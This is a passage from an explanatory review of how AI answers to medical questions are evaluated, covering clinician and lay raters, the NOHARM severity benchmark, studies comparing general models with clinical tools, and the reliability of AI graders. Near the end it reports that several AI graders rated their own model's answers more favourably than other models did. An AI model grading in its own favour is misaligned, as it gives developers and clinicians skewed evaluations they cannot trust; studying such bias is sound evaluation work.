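Clinicians may be harsher because they distrust AI. Shekar and colleagues tested this in a small additional study. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference on any of the three.

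General strictness can't explain this, since a strict physician would mark down both kinds of answer. However, only three physicians knew the source, and they rated the AI's answers in an earlier part of the study, before the doctors' answers. The result is enough to justify blinding raters, but not to estimate how much an AI label normally lowers ratings.

The effect was smaller for lay readers. In the third experiment, 100 people saw answers with a randomly chosen label attributing them to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels generally made little difference. Readers trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but the label did not significantly raise trust in low-accuracy ones.

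Distrust of AI could therefore explain part of the gap in studies where clinicians know they are rating AI answers. This explanation fits the intensive-care study, in which parents were more familiar and comfortable with language models than physicians were. It also fits the mental health study, in which nobody mentioned AI during the rating and therapists were as favourable as the public. But it can't explain the radiology results, because the readers were checking reports written by people.

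Of the five explanations, knowledge and the difficulty of noticing omissions have the best support, though the clearest evidence comes from human-written texts. The evidence that fluency misleads lay readers is also good. Risk tolerance and distrust of AI probably matter in some studies, but nobody has measured either well enough to say how much.

### Do clinicians flag too much?

Clinicians often fault each other's answers, which is one reason to doubt this comparison's assumption so far that their flags are mostly correct. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged answers to questions about radiation treatment for cancer and called 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) and 19 of 150 answers by three clinical experts (13%) potentially harmful. The experts had 4, 7 and 8 such answers, so the model did no worse than one of them.

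Similarly, the expert evaluator in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found factual errors in 17% of the physicians' answers, although a senior physician had discussed and approved each one before it went out. If the standard of care is what competent clinicians do, a rater who fails one in six or eight of their answers may be applying a stricter standard.

Competent clinicians make mistakes, so the flags may be right. In MDHJudgments, adjudicators upheld most of the first readers' flags, but those readers were looking for factual errors. Whether an answer is "potentially harmful" depends more on the rater's imagination, because almost any advice could harm somebody.

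Another reply is that flagging some good answers can be the right policy. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. If a share p of answers is faulty, a rater's behaviour implies this ratio:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = [(1 − p) / p] / e^(c × d′)

With 20 faults in 100 answers, (1 − p) / p is 4. The invented clinicians have a c of 0, so they act as if a miss were 4 times as bad as a false alarm. For the lay readers, c × d′ is 0.55, so they act as if a miss were 2.3 times as bad.

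Neither ratio seems high enough for the fever answer, where a miss could leave a newborn's infection untreated and a false alarm means that a developer rereads a good answer. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, clinicians with the same d′ should lower their threshold until they catch 97% of the faults. They would then also flag about 26% of the good answers, bringing the total flagged to 40. This threshold would be right, even though it would look unreasonably strict.

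That argument works for a safety check, where somebody reviews the flagged answers afterwards, but not for a published failure rate, because about half of those 40 answers would be fine. False alarms also do harm if developers respond to each one by adding another warning. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay readers had more trouble understanding the GPT-5 answers that physicians rated more complete and accurate. Clinicians should therefore flag generously when screening for danger, and a second clinician should confirm the flags before anyone reports them as failures.

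### What lay readers judge better

Only readers can say whether an answer made sense to them. Physicians can guess, sometimes well. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians usually preferred the radiologists' original reports to AI-simplified versions (74% of evaluations) but judged the AI versions better suited to patients (81%), so they could separate their own needs from the patient's. The cardiologists in the intensive-care study did this less well, since Han and colleagues mention summaries that clinicians rated low for helpfulness but parents found very helpful.

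Readability formulas also can't replace asking readers. The researchers had requested intensive-care summaries at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, but a formula based on word and sentence length put them at grade 10.6. Parents still rated their readability 3.36 out of 4. These parents had children with heart disease and may have already known many of the terms, so other families might find the summaries harder to read.

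Lay readers also know which advice they could follow and which wording they would find insulting or frightening. Among the consumers who checked Med-PaLM 2's answers, Black participants reported bias significantly more often than white participants, and younger people more often than older ones. Without a reference standard, we can't say which group was more accurate, but a panel of physicians could easily have missed what these readers objected to.

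However, readers can feel they have understood an answer when they haven't. They gave the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers 4.48 out of 5 for understanding, and a clear answer that leaves out a warning may make readers more confident than a muddled one that includes it. A better test is to ask lay readers what they would do next. For example, the parent of a three-week-old could read the fever answer and say whether they would give medicine and wait or leave for the hospital, and a pediatrician could judge whether that decision was safe.

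## How far do current answers fall short of clinical acceptability?

Failure rates in recent studies of AI medical answers run from zero to about 50%. The range is partly due to differences between models, and partly to the difficulty of the questions and the choice of pass mark. Few studies put doctors' own answers through the same test, and without that comparison a failure rate is hard to interpret. The figures also go out of date quickly. Draelos and colleagues found that 22% to 43% of answers were problematic, but they tested the chatbots of late 2024, and even the newest results below come mostly from the first half of 2026.

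### Severe errors in real consultations

The NOHARM benchmark is the most detailed test of how dangerous a model's mistakes could be. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, chose 100 cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They took ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. The questions are fairly hard, because a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist for help with each one.

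Eight language models then suggested what a doctor might do in each case, including bad ideas. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, separately rated each action on a nine-point scale that combines benefit and harm:

| Rating | What the rating means | Weight in the score |
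|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend it; leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Recommend it; leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Recommend it; leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Do not recommend it; doing it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Do not recommend it; doing it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Do not recommend it; doing it could cause severe harm | 24 |

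An AI grader checks which of these actions a model's answer recommends. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue treatment with the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, but more slowly and with drugs to prevent another reaction.

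The main results cover 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. In tests run mainly in May and June 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary system that never recommends anything, which had a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

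A system that recommends nothing can only make errors of omission, so that 37% means that only about 37 of the 100 cases contain an action whose omission counts as severe. Among those cases, the best system made a severe omission in at most 8% (2.9 / 37), while the worst may have done so in as many as two thirds. The risk for patients who urgently need something done is therefore much higher than the overall rates suggest.

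### How the severity-weighted score works

The overall NOHARM score combines two measures, both of which use the weights in the table:

- Precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the listed actions recommended
- Recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the appropriate actions in the case
- Score (F1) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

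Precision falls when an answer recommends something harmful, and recall falls when it leaves out something useful. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, one with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. One answer includes everything except the most important action, so its recall is 20/44, or 0.45. Another includes only the most important action and one of the moderate ones, so its recall is 32/44, or 0.73. If neither recommends anything inappropriate, their scores are 0.63 and 0.84. The second answer scores higher with only two of the seven actions, which is right if the action the first answer omitted could have saved the patient.

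Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking dependable, but the score has no direct clinical meaning because the weights don't come from asking patients or doctors how many mild harms equal a severe one. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret.

### What "95.5% concordance" means

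Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were 95.5% concordant. They counted three ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart, a rule taken from an established method for judging medical procedures. Two points is a large difference on this scale, because physicians who give an action a 7, an 8 and a 9 agree that the answer should include it but disagree about whether leaving it out would cause mild, moderate or severe harm.

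Three physicians who agreed that an action was appropriate would be 100% concordant even if they chose between 7, 8 and 9 at random. The 95.5% concordance is therefore good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but no evidence that they agreed on how much harm a mistake would cause.

Wu and colleagues also report a stricter measure of agreement. In 84% of cases, all three ratings were identical, or two were identical and the third was one point away. Ratings chosen at random would meet this standard about 56% of the time, so the physicians agreed somewhat on severity, but less than the 95.5% figure suggests.

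The headline harm rates are partly protected from this disagreement because an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. This rule prevents one overly cautious physician from inflating the rates, but it can also leave out errors that are severe. If each physician independently has an 80% chance of recognising a severe omission as severe, all three will do so only 51% of the time.

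### Doctors on the same cases

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 101 American physicians in general fields such as internal medicine and family medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The researchers scored the plans with the same list of actions and AI grader they used for the models.

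The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4, so the physicians' plans must have included some useful things that GPT-5.4's answers lacked.

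This is a fair comparison of written plans, but it favours thorough writers. A doctor who doesn't write "come back if the rash spreads" may still say it to the patient. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors and models may have treated as outside the task even though the instructions asked for complete plans. The trial is good evidence that general physicians write less complete plans than the best models, but weaker evidence that they would give worse care.

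### A comparison with the opposite result

In NOHARM, the clinical tools did better than the best general models. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) found the reverse. The first draft of that paper had no physician ratings and relied partly on HealthBench, with an OpenAI model as the only grader. In comments published by the journal, a reviewer objected that OpenAI had supplied the test, the grader and one of the top-scoring models.

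The researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

| System, tested in February 2026 | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1% to 3% |
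| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1% to 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1% to 3% |
| Google AI Overview (search summaries) | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 3.24 | 1% to 3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI (clinical tool) | 3.17 | 19% |

The physicians often gave the same answer different scores (alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20), but all twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They did not flag any system for harmful content significantly more often than the others, although 100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference in how often a rare problem occurs.

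In a third study, by contrast, a clinical tool did best. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. Doctors had asked OpenEvidence these questions in June 2026. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5, which usually gave the shorter answer.

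None of the researchers in this third study works for OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data and ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. The study also measured preference rather than acceptability. In about 40% of the comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians judged the two answers equally accurate, which could mean that both were excellent or that both were poor.

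### Why do the studies disagree?

Refusals could explain UpToDate's low score. Vishwanath and colleagues report 1,800 ratings, exactly three per response for six systems with 100 responses each, so the physicians seem to have scored refusals as well as answers. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions. If every refusal got a 1, its average for the questions it did answer was (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 3.68, about level with Gemini's. If every refusal got a 2, the average was 3.44. But OpenEvidence refused at most 3% of the questions, so even if its refusals got a 1, excluding them raises its score only from 3.24 to at most 3.31.

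NOHARM's heavy weighting of omissions doesn't seem to be the reason either. At a reviewer's request, Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the physicians' comments on low-scoring answers by type of problem. For OpenEvidence, they counted 12 comments about missing safety information and 15 about other incomplete content, compared with 4 and 8 for GPT-5.2. These counts are rough, because the comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, but they don't suggest that a test focused on omissions would have put OpenEvidence ahead.

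Changing the prompt can narrow the gap between general models and clinical tools. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to give complete recommendations, the general models' scores rose and the clinical tools' scores fell, but the clinical tools still scored higher.

The choice of general models can't be the main reason the studies disagree, because the two that favoured clinical tools included newer general models, which should have been harder to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both physician studies, as a preview version in the first. It scored well above OpenEvidence in February but lost to it more often than it won in June, so either OpenEvidence had improved or differences in how the studies were done explain the change.

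One such difference is how the researchers accessed the clinical tools. Vishwanath and colleagues typed the questions into the tools' websites, because the tools had no public API (a connection that lets software send questions directly). Wu and colleagues obtained API access from the companies and also tested some products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand, though the test dates differed slightly. Feng and colleagues used an API too, partly because copying text from a website can spoil the formatting or cut off part of the answer. Such damage would make an answer less clear. Clarity was OpenEvidence's weakest quality in the *Nature Medicine* study, at 2.84 out of 4, and NOHARM doesn't score it.

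The scoring method probably matters too. Vishwanath and colleagues had a panel of AI graders score answers to HealthBench questions, and GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study, who also compared answers to HealthBench questions, preferred OpenEvidence.

Commercial interests make the dispute harder to settle. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for the *Nature Medicine* paper's retraction and accused its researchers of wanting to build a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as required.

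Doctors' own habits don't settle which kind of tool is better either. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is the tool for looking up something simple, like a drug dose, while a tricky case goes to a general model. NOHARM's results on difficult cases suggest the opposite. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of tool would do best to test both on its own questions, through the interface its staff will use.

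### One set of answers, several pass rates

The psychiatry study shows how much a failure rate depends on the pass mark. Hish and colleagues asked about the antidepressant escitalopram and compared ChatGPT's answers with those of MIND, a system they had built from patient leaflets and similar material. The answers date from mid-2025, and the psychiatrists judged them on the agree, unsure or disagree form described earlier.

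| Pass mark | ChatGPT | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist agrees that the answer is accurate | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Psychiatrist agrees that it is complete | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Psychiatrist agrees that it is safe | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Psychiatrist agrees or is unsure that it is safe | about 95% | about 93% |
| Psychiatrist agrees on all three | 19% to 56% | 26% to 70% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published averages and percentages. The last row gives ranges because the study doesn't report how often an answer failed on more than one quality.

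ChatGPT's pass rate could be 95% or below 56%, depending on the rule, and either system can score higher. MIND declined to answer 12 of the 50 questions, and Hish and colleagues left those out. Counting them as incomplete would reduce MIND's rate from 70.3% to 53%. Declining may well be the safest response to some questions, but a patient who gets no answer still has to ask someone else.

A later study shows the same effect with newer models. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) covers 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each of four chatbots. Eight answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. None came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice, so the failure rate is 18.2% by one standard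 and zero by the other. These zeros are uncertain because the samples are small. A chatbot that gives misleading information 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of giving none in 11 answers.

The average scores in the *Nature Medicine* study leave the failure rate even less certain. If a 3 or a 4 counts as acceptable, Gemini's average of 3.62 could mean a failure rate anywhere from zero (all 3s and 4s) to 19% (81% 4s and the rest 2s). For OpenEvidence, the range is zero to 38%.

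### Questions designed to cause mistakes

In June 2026, Houston (2026) reported in the *Irish Times* article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of chatbot answers were "highly problematic". The figure and the list of chatbots match those in the *BMJ Open* study mentioned earlier, whose researchers wrote questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025, so the results were 16 months old when the article appeared.

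BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic to some degree.

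Of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. If half of the 250 questions were open-ended, 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with about 7% of the answers to questions that had a set answer. Answers about vaccines and cancer were better than those about nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance. The researchers acknowledge that their deliberately difficult questions may have made problems look more common than they are in ordinary use.

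BMJ Group's widely repeated statement that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic needs correcting. That would be 29 of its 50 answers, leaving only about 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality didn't differ significantly between chatbots. ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic at any level, and 52% for ChatGPT, which fits the overall rate of about 50%.

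Even questions that aren't hostile can lower models' scores. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each NOHARM case by changing details that a specialist judged irrelevant to the right advice, and every model did worse on the variants. Scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models, but a test that asks each question only once, in tidy form, will probably overstate how well both perform.

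### When clinicians' answers face the same test

The studies on psychiatry, the wrist injury and misinformation didn't have clinicians answer the same questions, so we can't tell how many of the clinicians' answers would have failed. The glucose-monitoring study did, and the AI did better than the clinicians. Six senior diabetes specialists in the UK wrote 144 answers in October and November 2025, and the GPT-5.1 system answered the same questions. The specialists then rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and none rated their own.

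The AI scored about 0.8 points higher than the specialists on the five-point scale, and raters recorded a major safety concern equally often for both groups, in 3 of 432 ratings (0.7%) each. Without the specialists' answers for comparison, readers could reasonably have taken the AI's 0.7% as a shortfall. But three such ratings per group are too few to rule out that one group gives dangerous advice several times as often as the other.

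The AI's lead was largest for empathy (1.06 points) and actionability (0.99), and smaller for clinical accuracy (0.56) and guideline adherence (0.50). The raters agreed very little about accuracy (single-rater ICC of 0.087). The system also had instructions not to tell patients to start a drug or change a dose, so it avoided some of the riskiest advice. Guo and colleagues therefore present it as an aid for explaining glucose data and preparing for appointments. The result is good evidence that a model can explain glucose data to patients in writing at least as well as busy specialists do, but it doesn't show that the model could manage patients' diabetes.

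Clinicians did even worse in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which used older models, including ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Llama. Raters marked 17.3% of the experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots' answers, and 9.8% as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7%. They marked none of the ChatGPT answers as incorrect. But "incorrect" included answers that lacked key information, so a surgeon's brief answer could be marked incorrect even if everything in it was accurate.

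These comparisons show that an AI failure rate of 5% or 10% isn't necessarily worse than what patients get now, though an AI answer isn't acceptable just because a doctor's answer scores lower.

### Potential harm is not actual harm

A severe error in NOHARM hurts nobody by itself. Someone has to act on the answer without noticing the problem, and the patient then has to be unlucky:

chance of harm = chance of a severe error × chance that someone acts on it × chance that acting on it causes harm

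Suppose people act on one in five severe errors, and one in ten of those actions causes severe harm. The best system's severe error rate of 2.9% would then lead to about 6 severely harmed patients per 10,000 consultations, and the worst system's 24.6% would lead to about 49. Nobody has measured either proportion for these cases, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

The 24.6% figure may also overstate the errors themselves. Wu and colleagues found that their AI grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. They caution that the rates describe performance on this set of cases and do not estimate how often patients come to harm. The physicians who rated the actions were also told to ignore cost, so a long list of tests may look better in the benchmark than it would in a clinic. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who likes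 OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all of its recommendations for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources.

The main reply is that a reviewing doctor may miss the errors that matter most. Most of the severe errors are omissions, and an incomplete answer from a usually reliable system looks just like a complete one. The trial offers some support for both sides. The physicians thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, so a human reader adds some protection. But they also ignored much of its good advice, so we can't assume that a doctor working with an AI will combine the strengths of both.

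Waiting for evidence of actual harm would also be slow. If a system harmed 6 patients in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 5,000 consultations to expect three cases, and the company might have replaced the model by then. Potential harm is therefore a sensible measure for comparing systems and finding faults before patients use them, but it poorly predicts how many patients a system will injure.

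### Could patients use the answers without a clinician's review?

A low pass rate on ordinary questions is a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but a high pass rate is much weaker evidence that a clinician is unnecessary, partly because the tests differ from how patients use the models. In NOHARM, doctors wrote the questions, and specialists added missing details to some cases so that the models had enough information, help that a patient at home doesn't have.

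Clinicians can also approve of an answer and still want the patient to talk to a doctor. In Hish and colleagues' study, psychiatrists judged most of the escitalopram answers accurate and safe, yet in 84.5% of their responses they said the patient needed to discuss the question with a doctor. A pass rate doesn't capture this need because it measures the quality of the text, and the need also depends on what could happen next, such as a side effect or a change in the patient's mood.

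Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what patients would do otherwise. Someone who can call a doctor today has little reason to accept a 3% risk of a severe error. For someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, the comparison with doing nothing is more relevant, and every system in NOHARM did better than doing nothing. But the 37% figure for doing nothing applies only if the patient gets no care at all, which is rare for someone who already has a primary care doctor.

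A pass rate is also an average, so it can be high even when the failures are concentrated among the patients who most need good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives every parent the fever answer from the earlier example, and 5% of those parents have a baby under three months old. Clinicians who know each child's age could reasonably pass the answer for the other 95%. The chatbot would then have a 95% pass rate, even though its answer was unacceptable for every baby who needed emergency care.

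## Can an AI grader stand in for a clinician?

Companies release new language models every few weeks, far faster than clinicians can rate their answers. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 12,000 simulated conversations between patients and an AI health assistant. Rating a whole answer took four minutes in CQA-Eval. At that rate, one clinician would need 800 hours to score every conversation once, so the team used AI graders. AI graders are also cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimate that using three models to grade MedHELM's open-ended answers cost at most $960 per model tested.

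### How a grader works

An AI grader receives a prompt with the patient's question, the answer and instructions for scoring it. Each prompt in *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) defines one type of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy, and gives three examples. The grader replies with a number from 0 to 1 and a sentence or two of justification, in a fixed format so that a program can extract the number. Five models each scored seven types of harm, so every answer took 35 requests.

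HealthBench's grader instead decides whether an answer meets each of the criteria that physicians wrote for the conversation. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation, the score is

score = points for the criteria met / total of the positive points

For the fever answer, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
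| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care | +10 | No |
| Asks the baby's age | +5 | No |
| Gives advice on fluids and on medicine dosed by weight | +5 | Yes |
| Says that a fever is nothing to worry about | −8 | No |

The answer scores 5 / 20 = 0.25.

To check an AI grader, researchers have clinicians judge a sample of the answers it graded. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three senior physicians judged one model's answers to 159 items. The developers would accept the grader if its agreement score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the margin of error around its score included the physicians' average. A small sample widens that margin, so a grader could pass the second test because too few answers were checked.

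### Agreement with physicians

Studies of yes/no criteria often measure agreement by macro-F1. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2 × cases where both say "met" / (2 × cases where both say "met" + disagreements)

and macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for "not met". Physicians voted "met" 77% of the time in HealthBench, and a grader that voted at random in that proportion would get a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

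OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes its F1 against physicians as 0.79, but gives no figure for the physicians themselves. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on open medical models, has a more useful result because it scores the grader and the physicians by the same method. Its grader, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had a macro-F1 of 0.698 on the 29,511 cases that physicians voted on, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

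In MedHELM, a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) scored 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The intraclass correlation between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. All three models are old, so current graders may do better.

Philipp and colleagues had nine models mark the German answers that their ten physicians had marked. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus in March 2026, while a typical physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine. The worst grader, the small Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327. The grading was fairly easy because each answer was a single word or short term and the prompt included a reference answer.

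### Why matching clinicians is weak proof

HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, so a grader that matches their level of agreement would disagree with a given physician about that often. Its mistakes could also distort the scores more than theirs, because a single grader applies the same biases to every answer.

Low agreement between clinicians is also easy to match. Bedi and colleagues tried BERTScore, which compares a text's meaning with that of a reference text and involves no clinical judgement. It reached 0.44, also slightly above the clinicians' 0.43. The jury did better than clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). On each of these tests, either BERTScore or the word-overlap measure ROUGE did better than the jury. Because the comparison covered only 56 answers, the jury's true overall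 figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69.

The comparison in MedHELM also gives the jury an advantage. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of at least two clinicians, but compared each clinician with only one colleague, whose scores are noisier than an average. The published figure of 0.43 for agreement between clinicians corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between two clinicians' scores. From this, we calculate that one clinician compared with the average of two others would get about 0.50, slightly more than the jury's 0.47.

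Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each physician with the consensus of the other nine. If they had used the average kappa between pairs of physicians (0.612) as the benchmark, both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini (0.616) would have appeared to outperform the physicians.

### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether AI graders can recognise answers that leave out something important. They used 540 answers from MedExpert, where clinicians had marked omissions and rated their severity, and 1,281 answers from HealthBench. The graders were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B. Each grader used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question.

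Each result is an AUC, which here is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives 0.5. The graders' AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding the HealthBench checklists for a reason explained below. The graders would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers would still have meant reading at least 90% of all the answers.

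Adding sample ratings and an instruction to look for missing information made the graders flag more answers, but didn't reliably help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini caught 57% of incomplete answers, up from 39%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the grader's threshold for flagging.

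DeLucia and colleagues then compared the reasons behind the verdicts. For each answer, GPT-5 Mini read the clinician's explanation and the grader's, and classified how far they overlapped. In 8,725 comparisons, both had judged the answer incomplete:

| Reasons for judging the answer incomplete | Share |
|---|---|
| Same core concern | 24.6% |
| Partial overlap | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

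In one example, the question was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the grader objected that it did not say when to stop exercising and seek care, or which conditions make lifting unsafe. This would count as agreement in a table of verdicts, but a developer who followed the grader's explanation would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

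When the AI graders called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not, the graders had mostly flagged gaps that the clinician considered inessential (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rating method). When the graders passed an answer that the clinician judged incomplete, they had usually not mentioned the omission (49% to 77%).

Half of the study doesn't compare graders directly with clinicians, because the HealthBench verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. An AI model also classified the reasons, guided by a small set of examples that two of the researchers had labelled. Cecil and Freedman found that MedExpert's clinicians missed some errors themselves. Mistakes in the clinicians' labels would pull a good grader's AUC towards 0.5, but would lower it that far only if the labels were close to random. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these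 three models to find omissions unaided, though stronger models may do better.

### Stricter or more lenient than clinicians?

PatientAgentBench used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as its jury. Eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations on the same five-point scales, with two to four clinicians per score.

| Dimension | Jury and clinicians within one point | Jury's average minus clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
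| Clinical safety | 79% | −0.95 |
| Accuracy of tasks such as booking | 84% | −0.67 |
| Triage | 84% | −0.52 |
| Completing the patient's request | 88% | +0.22 |

Clinicians' scores were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on the dimension. This is a loose measure, since two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. It also doesn't show how much the jury's strictness matters. The pass mark is 3, so a conversation that clinicians score 3.5 for safety would typically get about 2.5 from the jury and fail.

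Vatanparvar and colleagues consider the jury's strictness on safety desirable, because it is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. Like clinicians who flag generously, a strict jury is suited to screening but not to producing a published pass rate. Their choice of the 75 conversations may also make the jury look stricter than it is. They favoured conversations with extreme scores, presumably the jury's own. If many of those scores were unusually low, clinicians would tend to score the same conversations higher even if the jury were unbiased overall.

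Other AI graders have been too lenient. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 270 of 743 open-ended exam answers correct, while medical experts accepted only 220. The grader relied more than the experts did on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in the rest of the text.

Whether an AI grader seems lenient can also depend on which clinician it is compared with. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether answers were appropriate when important facts were missing. One clinician approved 52% of 50 answers and another approved 70%. All four AI graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second.

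In the German study, four of five AI graders accepted their own answers more often than graders from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers less often, by 4.4 points. The two best models in the study differed in accuracy by only 9.4 points, so a bias of this size could reverse a ranking. These figures compare AI graders with each other, so they don't show how far each one departed from the physicians.

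Using a jury, like averaging several clinicians, helps only with errors that its members don't share. In *No-Harm-Jury*, one model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and another's scores for false information were less than half the average. Taking the median stops one such model from deciding the result. But the best combination of graders that Philipp and colleagues found had a kappa only 0.001 higher than that of Gemini 3 Flash alone.

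### Can researchers correct the bias?

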